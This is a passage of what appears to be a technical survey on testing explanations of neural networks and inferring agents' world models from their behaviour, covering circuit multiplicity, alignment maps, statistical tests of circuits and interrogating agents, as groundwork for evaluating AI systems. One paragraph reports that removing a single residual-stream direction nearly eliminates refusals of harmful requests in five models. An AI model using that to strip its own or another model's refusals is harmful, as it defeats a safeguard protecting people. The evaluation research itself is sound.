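Y cancels, so a pair is informative only if X and Z change by different amounts between the base and the source. In the first pair both fall by 1, while in the second X falls by 3 and Z by 1. The evaluator can check this with arithmetic and discard uninformative pairs without running the network.

Random pairs would separate the explanations well enough here. If every number is drawn at random from 1 to 10, X and Z change by the same amount in only 6.7% of pairs. The wrong explanation is therefore only 6.7% accurate if the group really carries X+Y. But if the network output only whether the sum is above 16, the predictions 18 and 20 would both become "yes", and even the second source would not separate the explanations. The wrong explanation would then be 61% accurate across random pairs, compared with 0% on pairs chosen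 because the explanations disagree.

Rival explanations can also each be right for some inputs. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers, X, Y and Z, each from 1 to 10, and tested what each layer carries. Up to layer 4, they could locate the three numbers separately, but by layer 11 they could locate only the total. In between, each partial sum fitted some of the input pairs they tested. X+Y fitted best, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so Z can't affect how it processes Y. They therefore combine several algorithms and let the input determine which one applies. Inputs that fit none of the algorithms get no internal explanation, so a stricter accuracy requirement leaves fewer inputs explained.

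The explanation "this part carries X+Y+Z" had perfect accuracy at every layer, including layers where no addition had happened yet, because the tested part of the residual stream was large enough to carry everything that determines the answer. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence unless a rival explanation could have failed the same test.

### Many explanations can pass the same tests

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the explanations of a network that survive standard tests. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to try every circuit. They found 85 circuits that always gave the right answer, and the neurons in each circuit could be read as logic gates in 536 different ways on average. They also started from two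 candidate algorithms and looked for mappings between each algorithm and the network. They found 159 mappings with an interchange accuracy of 100%, including at least one for each algorithm.

The problem got worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, up to about four tasks. XOR has only four distinct inputs, apart from the noise added in training, so few input pairs could expose a wrong explanation. These counts therefore probably overstate the problem for networks with richer inputs. But in a network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

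A preference for small circuits doesn't solve this. In an example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, components A and B each copy the input X, and the output is 1 if either is 1. A circuit with only A reproduces the output perfectly, and so does one with only B. Choosing the smallest circuit would reject the correct one, which contains both. Setting single components settles the matter:

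| Experiment with X = 1 | Network's output | Circuit with A only | Circuit with B only | Circuit with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Set B to 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour in language models too. The proof relies on the large number of subsets of components in a large model. If three attention heads add 3, 2 and 1 to the score of the right answer, the first head alone has the same effect as the other two together, and such coincidences become more numerous as the number of heads grows. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in pretrained models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low, and less common when it was high.

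Researchers disagree about whether such circuits are really different. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that their circuits were interchangeable, but *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), which varied researchers' analysis choices, found circuits that were not. Jenner, Garriga-alonso and Zverev (2023) show in *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods* that three methods of testing explanations also disagree, with each accepting some explanations that another rejects.

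One reply is that explanations don't have to be unique. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) argues that a network need not have one true decomposition, because different purposes call for different descriptions. Méloux and colleagues accept that an explanation may only need to predict and control behaviour. But they fixed both the purpose and the kind of description, and still found explanations that differed in the algorithm or in its location in the network.

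An evaluator can ignore a conflict between rival explanations of a network if they predict the same result for every intervention that matters. If one explanation implies that removing an attention head disables a dangerous behaviour and another implies that a backup component will take over, the evaluator has to find out which is right.

### How freely may the mapping be chosen?

In trained networks, a variable is often spread across many neurons that also carry other information, unlike the variables discussed so far, which each belonged to a group of neurons. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a network that judges whether two pairs of objects show the same relation (both pairs match, or neither does). Researchers could not match sets of its neurons to the obvious algorithm, which compares the objects within each pair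 and then compares the two results. They succeeded after rotating the space of activations, which replaces individual neurons with weighted combinations of neurons.

Distributed alignment search uses gradient descent to find the rotation with the best match. The function that converts activations into the new variables is called an alignment map, and it doesn't have to be a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task fits every network that performs it, under fairly weak assumptions. The main ones are that different inputs always produce different internal states and that, at every layer, some internal state leads to each possible output. The saved activations then identify the inputs they came from. A sufficiently complicated map can therefore work out the algorithm's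 answer from the activations and insert a state that produces it, in which case the map performs the computation that the explanation attributes to the network.

This also happens in practice. Sutter and colleagues trained complex maps on language models with random weights, which can't do the task with Mary and John. The maps still reached 100% interchange accuracy for an algorithm that tracks the order of the names. Rotations came close to 100% only in a fully trained model.

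Sutter and colleagues tested a complex map on names that were not in its training data. Its accuracy was low, so it had largely memorised its training examples. An evaluator should therefore test such maps on new content as well as new combinations of old content.

Another safeguard is to allow only simple maps. Geiger and colleagues hold that whether a network implements an algorithm depends on which maps are allowed, and most researchers allow only linear ones. This excludes the complicated maps in the proof, but it may also miss variables that a network encodes non-linearly, as some small recurrent networks do.

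### False matches with linear maps

Linear maps can produce false matches too. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine testing whether a language model uses a woman as the subject of a sentence to choose the plural verb "are", and a man to choose "is". No competent model does this. But suppose the model has one neuron that records gender and has no effect on anything, and a separate direction that controls the verb:

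| State | Gender neuron | Verb direction (above 0 gives "are") |
|---|---|---|
| "The man", normal run | −3 | −1 |
| "The woman", normal run | +3 | −1 |
| "The man", after the patch | 0 | +2 |

The patch copies the second state's value along the diagonal between the two directions into the first state. Moving along the diagonal changes both numbers equally, here by 3, so the model now produces "are". The difference between the inputs came from the gender neuron and the effect came from the verb direction, although the model never connects them.

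Sutter and colleagues found such false features in real models. In Pythia-1B, a linear map slightly more flexible than a rotation made the subject's gender appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Two-digit addition in Llama-3.1-8B is a more troubling case, since a variable for carrying the one is a plausible part of the algorithm. In 27 + 64 = 91, patching in "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change the answer to 81. They could not find a variable with this effect using rotations, but they found one using the more flexible map.

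Two further interventions suggest that the model doesn't use this variable to add. Removing the two dimensions that the map relied on lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, though another part of the model might have compensated. Sutter and colleagues also moved the internal state to many points in the plane formed by these two dimensions. The direction that separated sums with and without a carry was perpendicular to the direction that changed the answer. In ordinary subject-verb agreement, where the model does connect the two, the directions were not perpendicular.

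Checking for unnatural internal states may not catch this error, because the patched state can be one the model normally reaches on other inputs. An evaluator who finds a variable through interchange interventions should also remove it and see whether the behaviour degrades.

### Statistical tests of circuits

The success rate of even a well-chosen intervention depends on the prompts sampled. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) study claims such as "some set of at most three heads carries the answer in over 90% of cases". They patch in the set's activations from a source prompt and count a success when the model then prefers the source prompt's answer.

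The simple method is to try all the candidate sets on the same batch of prompts and accept the claim if any set scores above 90%. With many candidates, one may do so by luck. When the best set's true score was 89.5%, this method accepted the false claim 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% with 2,000.

He and colleagues instead accumulate evidence after every intervention and stop only when it is strong enough to keep the probability of a false claim below a chosen level $\alpha$. Their method accepted none of the false claims in 3,600 simulated tests. The minimum cost resembles the lower bound for FOCUS. If a method is certain to confirm the claim eventually, the average number of interventions it needs is at least

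$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D^*},$$

where $D^*$ is the evidence per intervention against the closest situation in which the claim is false. With $\alpha$ at 5% and a threshold of 90%, a single candidate set that succeeds 95% of the time needs at least 179 interventions. One that succeeds 91% of the time needs about 5,200. The cost grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap to the threshold. In tests on GPT-2 models and a recurrent network, actual costs were 3.5 to 19 times the minimum.

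He and colleagues then tested 223 claims about seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters and confirmed 220. Before each test, they registered the claim and a range for its expected cost, and 89% of the costs fell within their ranges.

Confirming that a proposed set of heads works is relatively easy, just as verifying a causal graph is easier than finding one. Showing that no smaller set works takes many more interventions, because every smaller set has to be tested. Ruling out all single heads took about 1,000 interventions per model, and ruling out all pairs took 100,000 to 300,000. These tests revealed differences that were not visible in the models' accuracy. Three models from one family recall capital cities almost perfectly, but the smallest working set has two heads in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and three in both the 0.5-billion and 3-billion ones.

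The same method confirmed, with 120 to 200 interventions per model, that removing a single direction from the residual stream nearly eliminates refusals of harmful requests in five models. Refusal rates fell from between 65% and 91% to at most 1.4%. He and colleagues conclude that refusals "depend on one direction". The test supports only the narrower conclusion that at least one such direction exists, because removing a different direction might work as well.

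A precise estimate is also of little use if the score ranks the wrong circuit higher. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of circuits of equal size on two scores: how closely a circuit's output probabilities matched the full model's, and how often it gave the right kind of answer on new prompts. Among circuits from four discovery methods, the first score ranked the circuit that gave the right kind of answer less often higher in 13% to 24% of pairs.

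Some of these reversals may only reflect the difference between matching probabilities and matching answers, since both scores replaced activations outside the circuit with activations from other prompts. The choice of replacement can matter much more. Geng and colleagues made small and large edits to a known circuit for comparing years, and the share of reversals was 4% when the replacements were activations from other prompts and 53% when they were zeros. An evaluator shouldn't choose between rival circuits by zero ablation alone.

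### Stopping when the survivors agree

If the aim is to predict what will happen under certain interventions, the evaluator can stop before only one explanation is left. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, turn this into a procedure:

1. Start with all the candidate explanations that fit the existing data.
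2. Find an intervention within a set cost limit for which at least two of them predict different results. By default, take the cheapest.
3. Run it on the real system and discard every candidate that predicted the wrong result.
4. Repeat until no intervention within the limit separates the remaining candidates.

If the original list included the true explanation, the evaluator never discards it, so all the surviving explanations predict correctly for every intervention within the limit, and the evaluator can use any of them. If the candidates fall into $C$ groups that make different predictions and each experiment has two possible results, any method needs at least $\log_2 C$ experiments in the worst case. Finding a separating intervention can be computationally hard, but it is manageable when each intervention changes only a few variables.

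Khanzadeh and colleagues tried this on image classifiers trained on pictures of three handwritten digits, in which ink colour was correlated with digit size. The classifiers made no errors on new pictures of the same kind. When an edit changed a single digit and broke the correlation with colour, the classifiers' outputs differed from shape-based labels 26% of the time. The procedure needed an average of 13.6 edits per picture to certify which properties a classifier was responding to.

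The guarantee fails if the true explanation isn't among the candidates. Khanzadeh and colleagues tested networks that bypass a component every candidate relies on, and found that the procedure could finish normally and issue a false certificate. Twenty additional random interventions exposed 69% of these certificates, so it is worth keeping some runs for random checks, even though they missed almost a third.

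### Agents that propose and test explanations

Language models can now help list the candidate explanations. In 2024, Tamar Rott Shaham, Sarah Schwettmann and colleagues introduced MAIA, a "multimodal automated interpretability agent". It gives a model that handles text and images tools for studying vision networks. The model finds the pictures that most activate a neuron, proposes an explanation, generates or edits pictures to test it, and revises the explanation after seeing how the neuron responds. For example, if a neuron responds to pictures of dogs on grass, pictures of a dog indoors and of an empty lawn would test whether it responds to the dog or the grass.

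MAIA's descriptions predicted neurons' responses about as well as human experts' descriptions did, including on artificial neurons with known functions. But it sometimes wrongly confirmed its first guess, a weakness language models also show on Wason's number task. In 2025, Christy Li and colleagues built an agent that checks whether its explanation predicts the network's behaviour and starts a new round of experiments if it doesn't. This check improved the results on 130 vision models with planted dependencies.

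A description can predict when a component is active without showing what the component does. Joshi and colleagues note that automated descriptions of features are evidence of correlation and can score highly even for random structure. Changing a picture and watching a neuron tests only what activates the neuron, so the agent also has to change the neuron and watch the output. The false features in Llama and Pythia show why both tests should be run on the same direction.

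## Probing an agent through its environment

An evaluator who cannot see inside an agent can still change its situation and watch what it does. For example, someone testing a delivery robot in a simulator can move a package or flood a road. If the evaluator chooses these changes well, the robot's responses show what effects its actions have, and sometimes what it must be expecting to happen.

### Interrogating an agent about its actions

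*Asking the Right Questions* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2019) presents an algorithm that works out what an agent's actions do. It describes each action by its preconditions (facts that must hold for the agent to take the action) and its effects (facts that the action changes). The evaluator supplies a vocabulary of facts, such as "the truck is at the depot", and the agent supplies the names of its actions.

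An action can require a fact to be true, require it to be false or ignore it. It can also make the fact true, make it false or leave it alone. Two of these nine combinations are redundant, because making a fact true changes nothing if the action already requires it to be true, and the same holds for false. That leaves seven combinations for each pair of an action and a fact, so two actions and five facts allow $7^{10}$ models, or about 280 million.

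Each question consists of a starting state and a plan. The agent carries out as much of the plan as it can in a simulator, and the algorithm records how many steps succeeded and the final state. Suppose three models of a truck's "load" action remain:

| Model | Truck at depot, package elsewhere | Truck and package at depot |
|---|---|---|
| A | cannot load | package in truck, no longer at depot |
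| B | cannot load | package in truck, still listed at depot |
| C | package in truck | package in truck, still listed at depot |

Starting with both at the depot identifies model A if it is correct. Otherwise, starting with the package elsewhere separates B from C.

The algorithm settles one detail at a time:

1. It picks a detail, such as whether "load" requires the package to be at the depot, and forms the three possible versions. It leaves all the details it has not yet considered blank.
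2. For each pair of versions, a planning program looks for a starting state and plan that lead to different predictions. The starting states come from letting the agent wander at random.
3. The agent carries out the plan, and the algorithm discards any version that predicted the wrong result.

Discarding a version early also removes every more detailed model built on it, three after one more detail and nine after two.

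If the agent cannot finish the plan, the cause may be a precondition the algorithm has not yet considered, so the algorithm cannot discard either version. It then finds a stored state in which the agent can perform the failed action and adds facts one at a time to see which matter.

In a logistics problem with 18 facts and six actions, there are 216 details to settle and about $10^{91}$ possible models. The algorithm found the right one with 68 questions, none with a plan longer than three steps. In a simulator called Doors, which showed its states as images, the algorithm used 252 questions on average to settle 40 details, although Verma and colleagues report that they never needed as many questions as there were details.

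Verma and Srivastava (2021) explain in *Learning Causal Models of Autonomous Agents using Interventions* that these questions are causal experiments because the interrogation algorithm chooses the starting state and the plan. Changing the starting state tests the preconditions, and dictating the plan tests the effects. If every recorded journey happened to start from a blue location, a program that learns only from the recordings may conclude that trucks can't leave from anywhere else. The interrogation algorithm can test this by putting a truck at a location of another colour and telling it to drive.

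Verma and Srivastava prove that the recovered model is sound and complete, meaning it contains all the agent's true causal relationships and no spurious ones. The proof assumes a deterministic environment with a fully visible state, and an agent that does not change during the questioning. The evaluator's vocabulary must also cover everything that affects the actions, and each action's preconditions must be a list of facts that must all hold. A language-model agent that gives different answers to the same prompt violates these assumptions.

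They also consider asking the agent which precondition was missing when an action failed. Two questions per action would then be enough, one about a state where the action fails and one about a state where it succeeds. But an agent that doesn't know its own preconditions would have to try the action in every state to answer. The evaluator would also have to trust the agent's explanation, whereas with the original questions the evaluator only has to trust the simulator.

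Interrogation shows what an agent can do but not what it would choose to do, because the evaluator dictates the plan. To learn what an agent expects to happen, the evaluator has to let it choose its own plan.

### Finding the point where a decision switches

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that an agent's decisions can reveal a causal model of its environment. The evaluator must know the agent's goal. The evaluator then mixes two changes to the environment and finds the proportion at which the agent's decision switches.

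Suppose an agent sends parcels by road or rail. Rail always earns 6 points. The road earns 10 if it is open and 0 if it is flooded. The evaluator wants to know what flood risk the agent's choices imply in a storm:

1. The evaluator creates a storm in the simulator and tells the agent. It chooses rail.
2. The evaluator holds the road open and tells the agent. It chooses the road.
3. The evaluator creates a storm with probability $q$ and otherwise holds the road open. The agent knows $q$ but not which of the two has happened.
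4. The evaluator varies $q$ and finds that the agent switches from road to rail at $q = 0.571$.

If $p$ is the chance that a storm floods the road, the road earns on average

$$q \cdot 10(1-p) + (1-q) \cdot 10 = 10 - 10qp.$$

At the switching point this must equal the 6 points from rail, so $p = 0.4/q = 0.70$.

Two more switching points complete the model:

| With probability $q$ | Otherwise | Agent switches at | Implied flood risk |
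|---|---|---|---|
| the evaluator creates a storm | the evaluator holds the road open | 0.571 | 70% |
| the evaluator prevents storms | the evaluator floods the road | 0.750 | 20% |
| the weather is left alone | the evaluator floods the road | 0.857 | 30% |

Creating or preventing a storm changes the flood risk, so the implied causal graph has an arrow from storms to floods. If the arrow pointed the other way, the risk would have been 30% in all three cases. The evaluator can also work out the natural probability of a storm, $s$, from $0.7s + 0.2(1-s) = 0.3$, which gives $s = 0.2$.

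The general method works backwards in the same way, from the variables that directly affect the payoff to their causes, and then to the causes of those. Richens and Everitt prove that if the agent always decides optimally, its decisions determine the graph and the probabilities for every variable that affects the payoff, directly or indirectly. The only exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as a variable that changes the spread of the payoff but not its average, and so never alters the best decision.

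The theorem requires the agent to adapt to a large set of changes, including fixing any variable, transforming its value without regard to the other variables, hiding some of the agent's inputs, and every mixture of these. It also assumes that no single decision is best in all environments and that the decision does not affect the variables that determine the payoff. Richens and Everitt expect that this last assumption could be dropped.

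Their method estimates the switching point by trying random values of $q$ and counting how often the agent picks each option. In the example, this would take roughly 245,000 questions for an error of about 0.001. With two options and an optimal agent, halving the range of possible values with each question narrows the switching point to a range of 0.001 in ten questions.

Real agents are rarely optimal. An agent's regret is how much it loses on average compared with the best decision. Suppose the parcel agent's regret can be up to half a point. In the storm experiment, road and rail differ by at most half a point on average when $q$ is between 0.50 and 0.64, so the agent may switch anywhere in this range. The implied flood risk is then between 62% and 80%, compared with between 13% and 26% when storms are prevented. These ranges don't overlap, so the evaluator can still tell that storms cause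 floods.

The error in the recovered probabilities generally grows in proportion to the regret when the regret is small. The recovered graph may also lack arrows for weak effects. Richens and Everitt tested the method on simulated agents in 1,000 random environments, each with two hidden variables.

### Agents that pursue goals over many steps

Most agents do affect their environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, cover this case by varying the agent's goals instead of its environment. They take an agent that can pursue a sequence of sub-goals and let it choose between two incompatible sequences. The agent's first action shows which sequence it treats as more achievable.

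Suppose a robot lifts a cup with an unknown chance of success and has to use the same movement every time. The evaluator asks for 100 attempts and has the robot commit beforehand to one of two goals, succeeding more than $k$ times or succeeding at most $k$ times. If the robot prefers "more than $k$" when $k$ is below 70 and "at most $k$" when $k$ is 70 or higher, its choices imply a success rate of about 70%.

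The theorem covers agents that can handle goals with up to $n$ sub-goals and achieve each goal with at least $1-\delta$ times the highest possible probability. If $P$ is the true probability that an action in one state leads to another state, the evaluator can recover an estimate $\hat{P}$ with

$$|\hat{P} - P| \leq \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

These are the bounds for some typical values:

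| Sub-goals ($n$) | Failure rate ($\delta$) | True probability ($P$) | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.105 |
| 1,001 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.024 |
| 1,001 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.071 |
| 51 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.021 |

An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent can still reveal a fairly accurate model if its goals are long enough. But for the rare event in the last row, the possible error is twice the event's probability, so the agent might treat the event as impossible and still meet the performance requirement. Evaluators therefore can't rely on an agent's general competence as evidence that it expects rare disasters.

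The result doesn't hold for agents that care only about the next state. Richens and colleagues prove that even if such an agent is optimal, its choices put no useful limit on any of the probabilities. The parcel agent also made single decisions, but the evaluator could compare the flood risk with a known probability, $q$. When the evaluator can vary only the goals, the repeated attempts provide the comparison instead.

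In a test with 20 states and five actions, every agent failed completely at some goals, so $\delta$ was 1 and the theorem gave no guarantee. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and their error shrank roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Good average performance by the agent therefore seems to be enough to recover the probabilities, at least in small environments.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) proves a related result for average regret and for agents that act partly at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the 2025 theorem to environments the agent can only partly observe.

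Models recovered by varying goals contain less causal information than those recovered by varying the environment. They predict what will follow an action, but they can't show whether storms cause floods or the reverse if both appear in the same time step. *What Capable Agents Must Know* adds that such models generally don't settle counterfactual questions. For example, if two treatments each cure half of all patients, those figures don't show whether a patient who recovered with one would also have recovered with the other.

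### What behaviour alone cannot settle

The parcel example relied on knowing that the agent valued rail at 6 points. Suppose the agent believes that storms flood the road 70% of the time but values rail at 5 points. It will switch at $q = 0.714$, and an evaluator who assumes 6 points will infer a flood risk of 56%. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, notes that without further assumptions, an evaluator cannot infer both the agent's goal and its model from its behaviour, because many pairs of goals and models produce the same behaviour.

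A control experiment can catch this mistake. If the evaluator floods the road with a known probability and otherwise holds it open, the agent's beliefs about storms no longer matter. An agent that values rail at 6 points will switch to rail when the flood risk reaches 40%, and one that values it at 5 will switch at 50%. But this assumes that the agent believes what the evaluator tells it and cares only about the points.

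Another limitation is that the theorems recover the true environment, which the evaluator may already know. Finding an agent's false beliefs is often more important for safety. Levine gives the example of a delivery drone whose map labels a highway as the destination. Richens and colleagues show that their method returns the agent's own model, with the same error bound, if the agent acts nearly optimally according to that model. The evaluator can't confirm this condition from the agent's success rate, because an agent that plans perfectly with a wrong map will also fail.

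*Dual-Frontier* (2026) separates failures of planning from failures of the world model by comparing the average scores of three policies: the agent's usual policy, the policy it would follow with a perfect world model, and a reference policy known to be nearly optimal. If scores lie between 0 and 1, about 960 runs of each policy are enough to estimate the loss from the faulty world model to within 0.1, with 95% confidence. The estimate of the agent's other losses has an additional error because the reference policy may fall short of optimal. More runs of the usual policy alone cannot replace the comparison, so the evaluator needs a way to give the agent a perfect world model, which is usually impossible from outside.

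The theorems also do not show how the agent stores its model, or whether it uses one to plan. A huge table listing the best decision for every situation would pass the same tests as an agent that reasons about storms and floods. If the number of tests is limited, an agent that had memorised only the tested situations would also pass, but it could behave very differently in new ones.

An agent may also know more than its choices reveal, for instance if it has an accurate model but plans badly. Richens and colleagues point out that reading the agent's activations may uncover such knowledge where their method fails. Their method has the advantage of working when the weights are private.

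### When answers are random samples

The extraction theorem of Richens and Everitt assumes unlimited, exact knowledge of the agent's policy. A real evaluator asks a question and sees one action, which may differ the next time it asks. In September 2026, Levine posed the realistic version as an open problem. If each question returns one randomly sampled action, how many experiments does an evaluator need to recover the graph and its probabilities to a given accuracy, and how does that number depend on the agent's regret? He suggests starting with two-variable systems, such as storms and floods.

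The parcel example shows why this is harder. Suppose the road is worth $\Delta$ points more than rail, and the agent chooses the road with probability $1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$. When $q$ is 0.1 away from the switching point, the agent picks the better option 67% of the time, and the majority of about 20 answers is right 95% of the time. When $q$ is only 0.01 away, the agent picks the better option 52% of the time, and about 2,200 answers are needed for the majority to be as reliable. The halving strategy soon reaches values this close, so it needs a rule for when to stop.

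Collecting more answers can't remove the error caused by regret. If the agent has a consistent half-point bias towards rail, it will switch at $q = 0.50$, and the implied flood risk will be 80% however often the evaluator repeats the question. An evaluator who doesn't know about the bias can at best report a range, like the 62% to 80% above.

Stronger interventions may help. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) recovered causal graphs from recordings of several agents acting together. In every environment tested, the graphs had fewer errors when the interventions were stronger. Larger samples made the results more stable. But this method learns from the recorded behaviour of the whole system, so it doesn't answer Levine's question about a single agent's policy.

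With a language-model agent, the evaluator can describe a mixture of situations in the prompt and sample as many answers as the budget allows. It is harder to meet the other two requirements, that the agent's goal is known and that its decisions are nearly optimal. *Propensity Inference* tests whether a change in the environment makes some behaviour more common, which requires neither. If a change doubles the rate of a harmful action from 5% to 10%, about 430 runs with the change and 430 without it give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The result would show that the change affects the agent's behaviour, but not what the agent believed or wanted.
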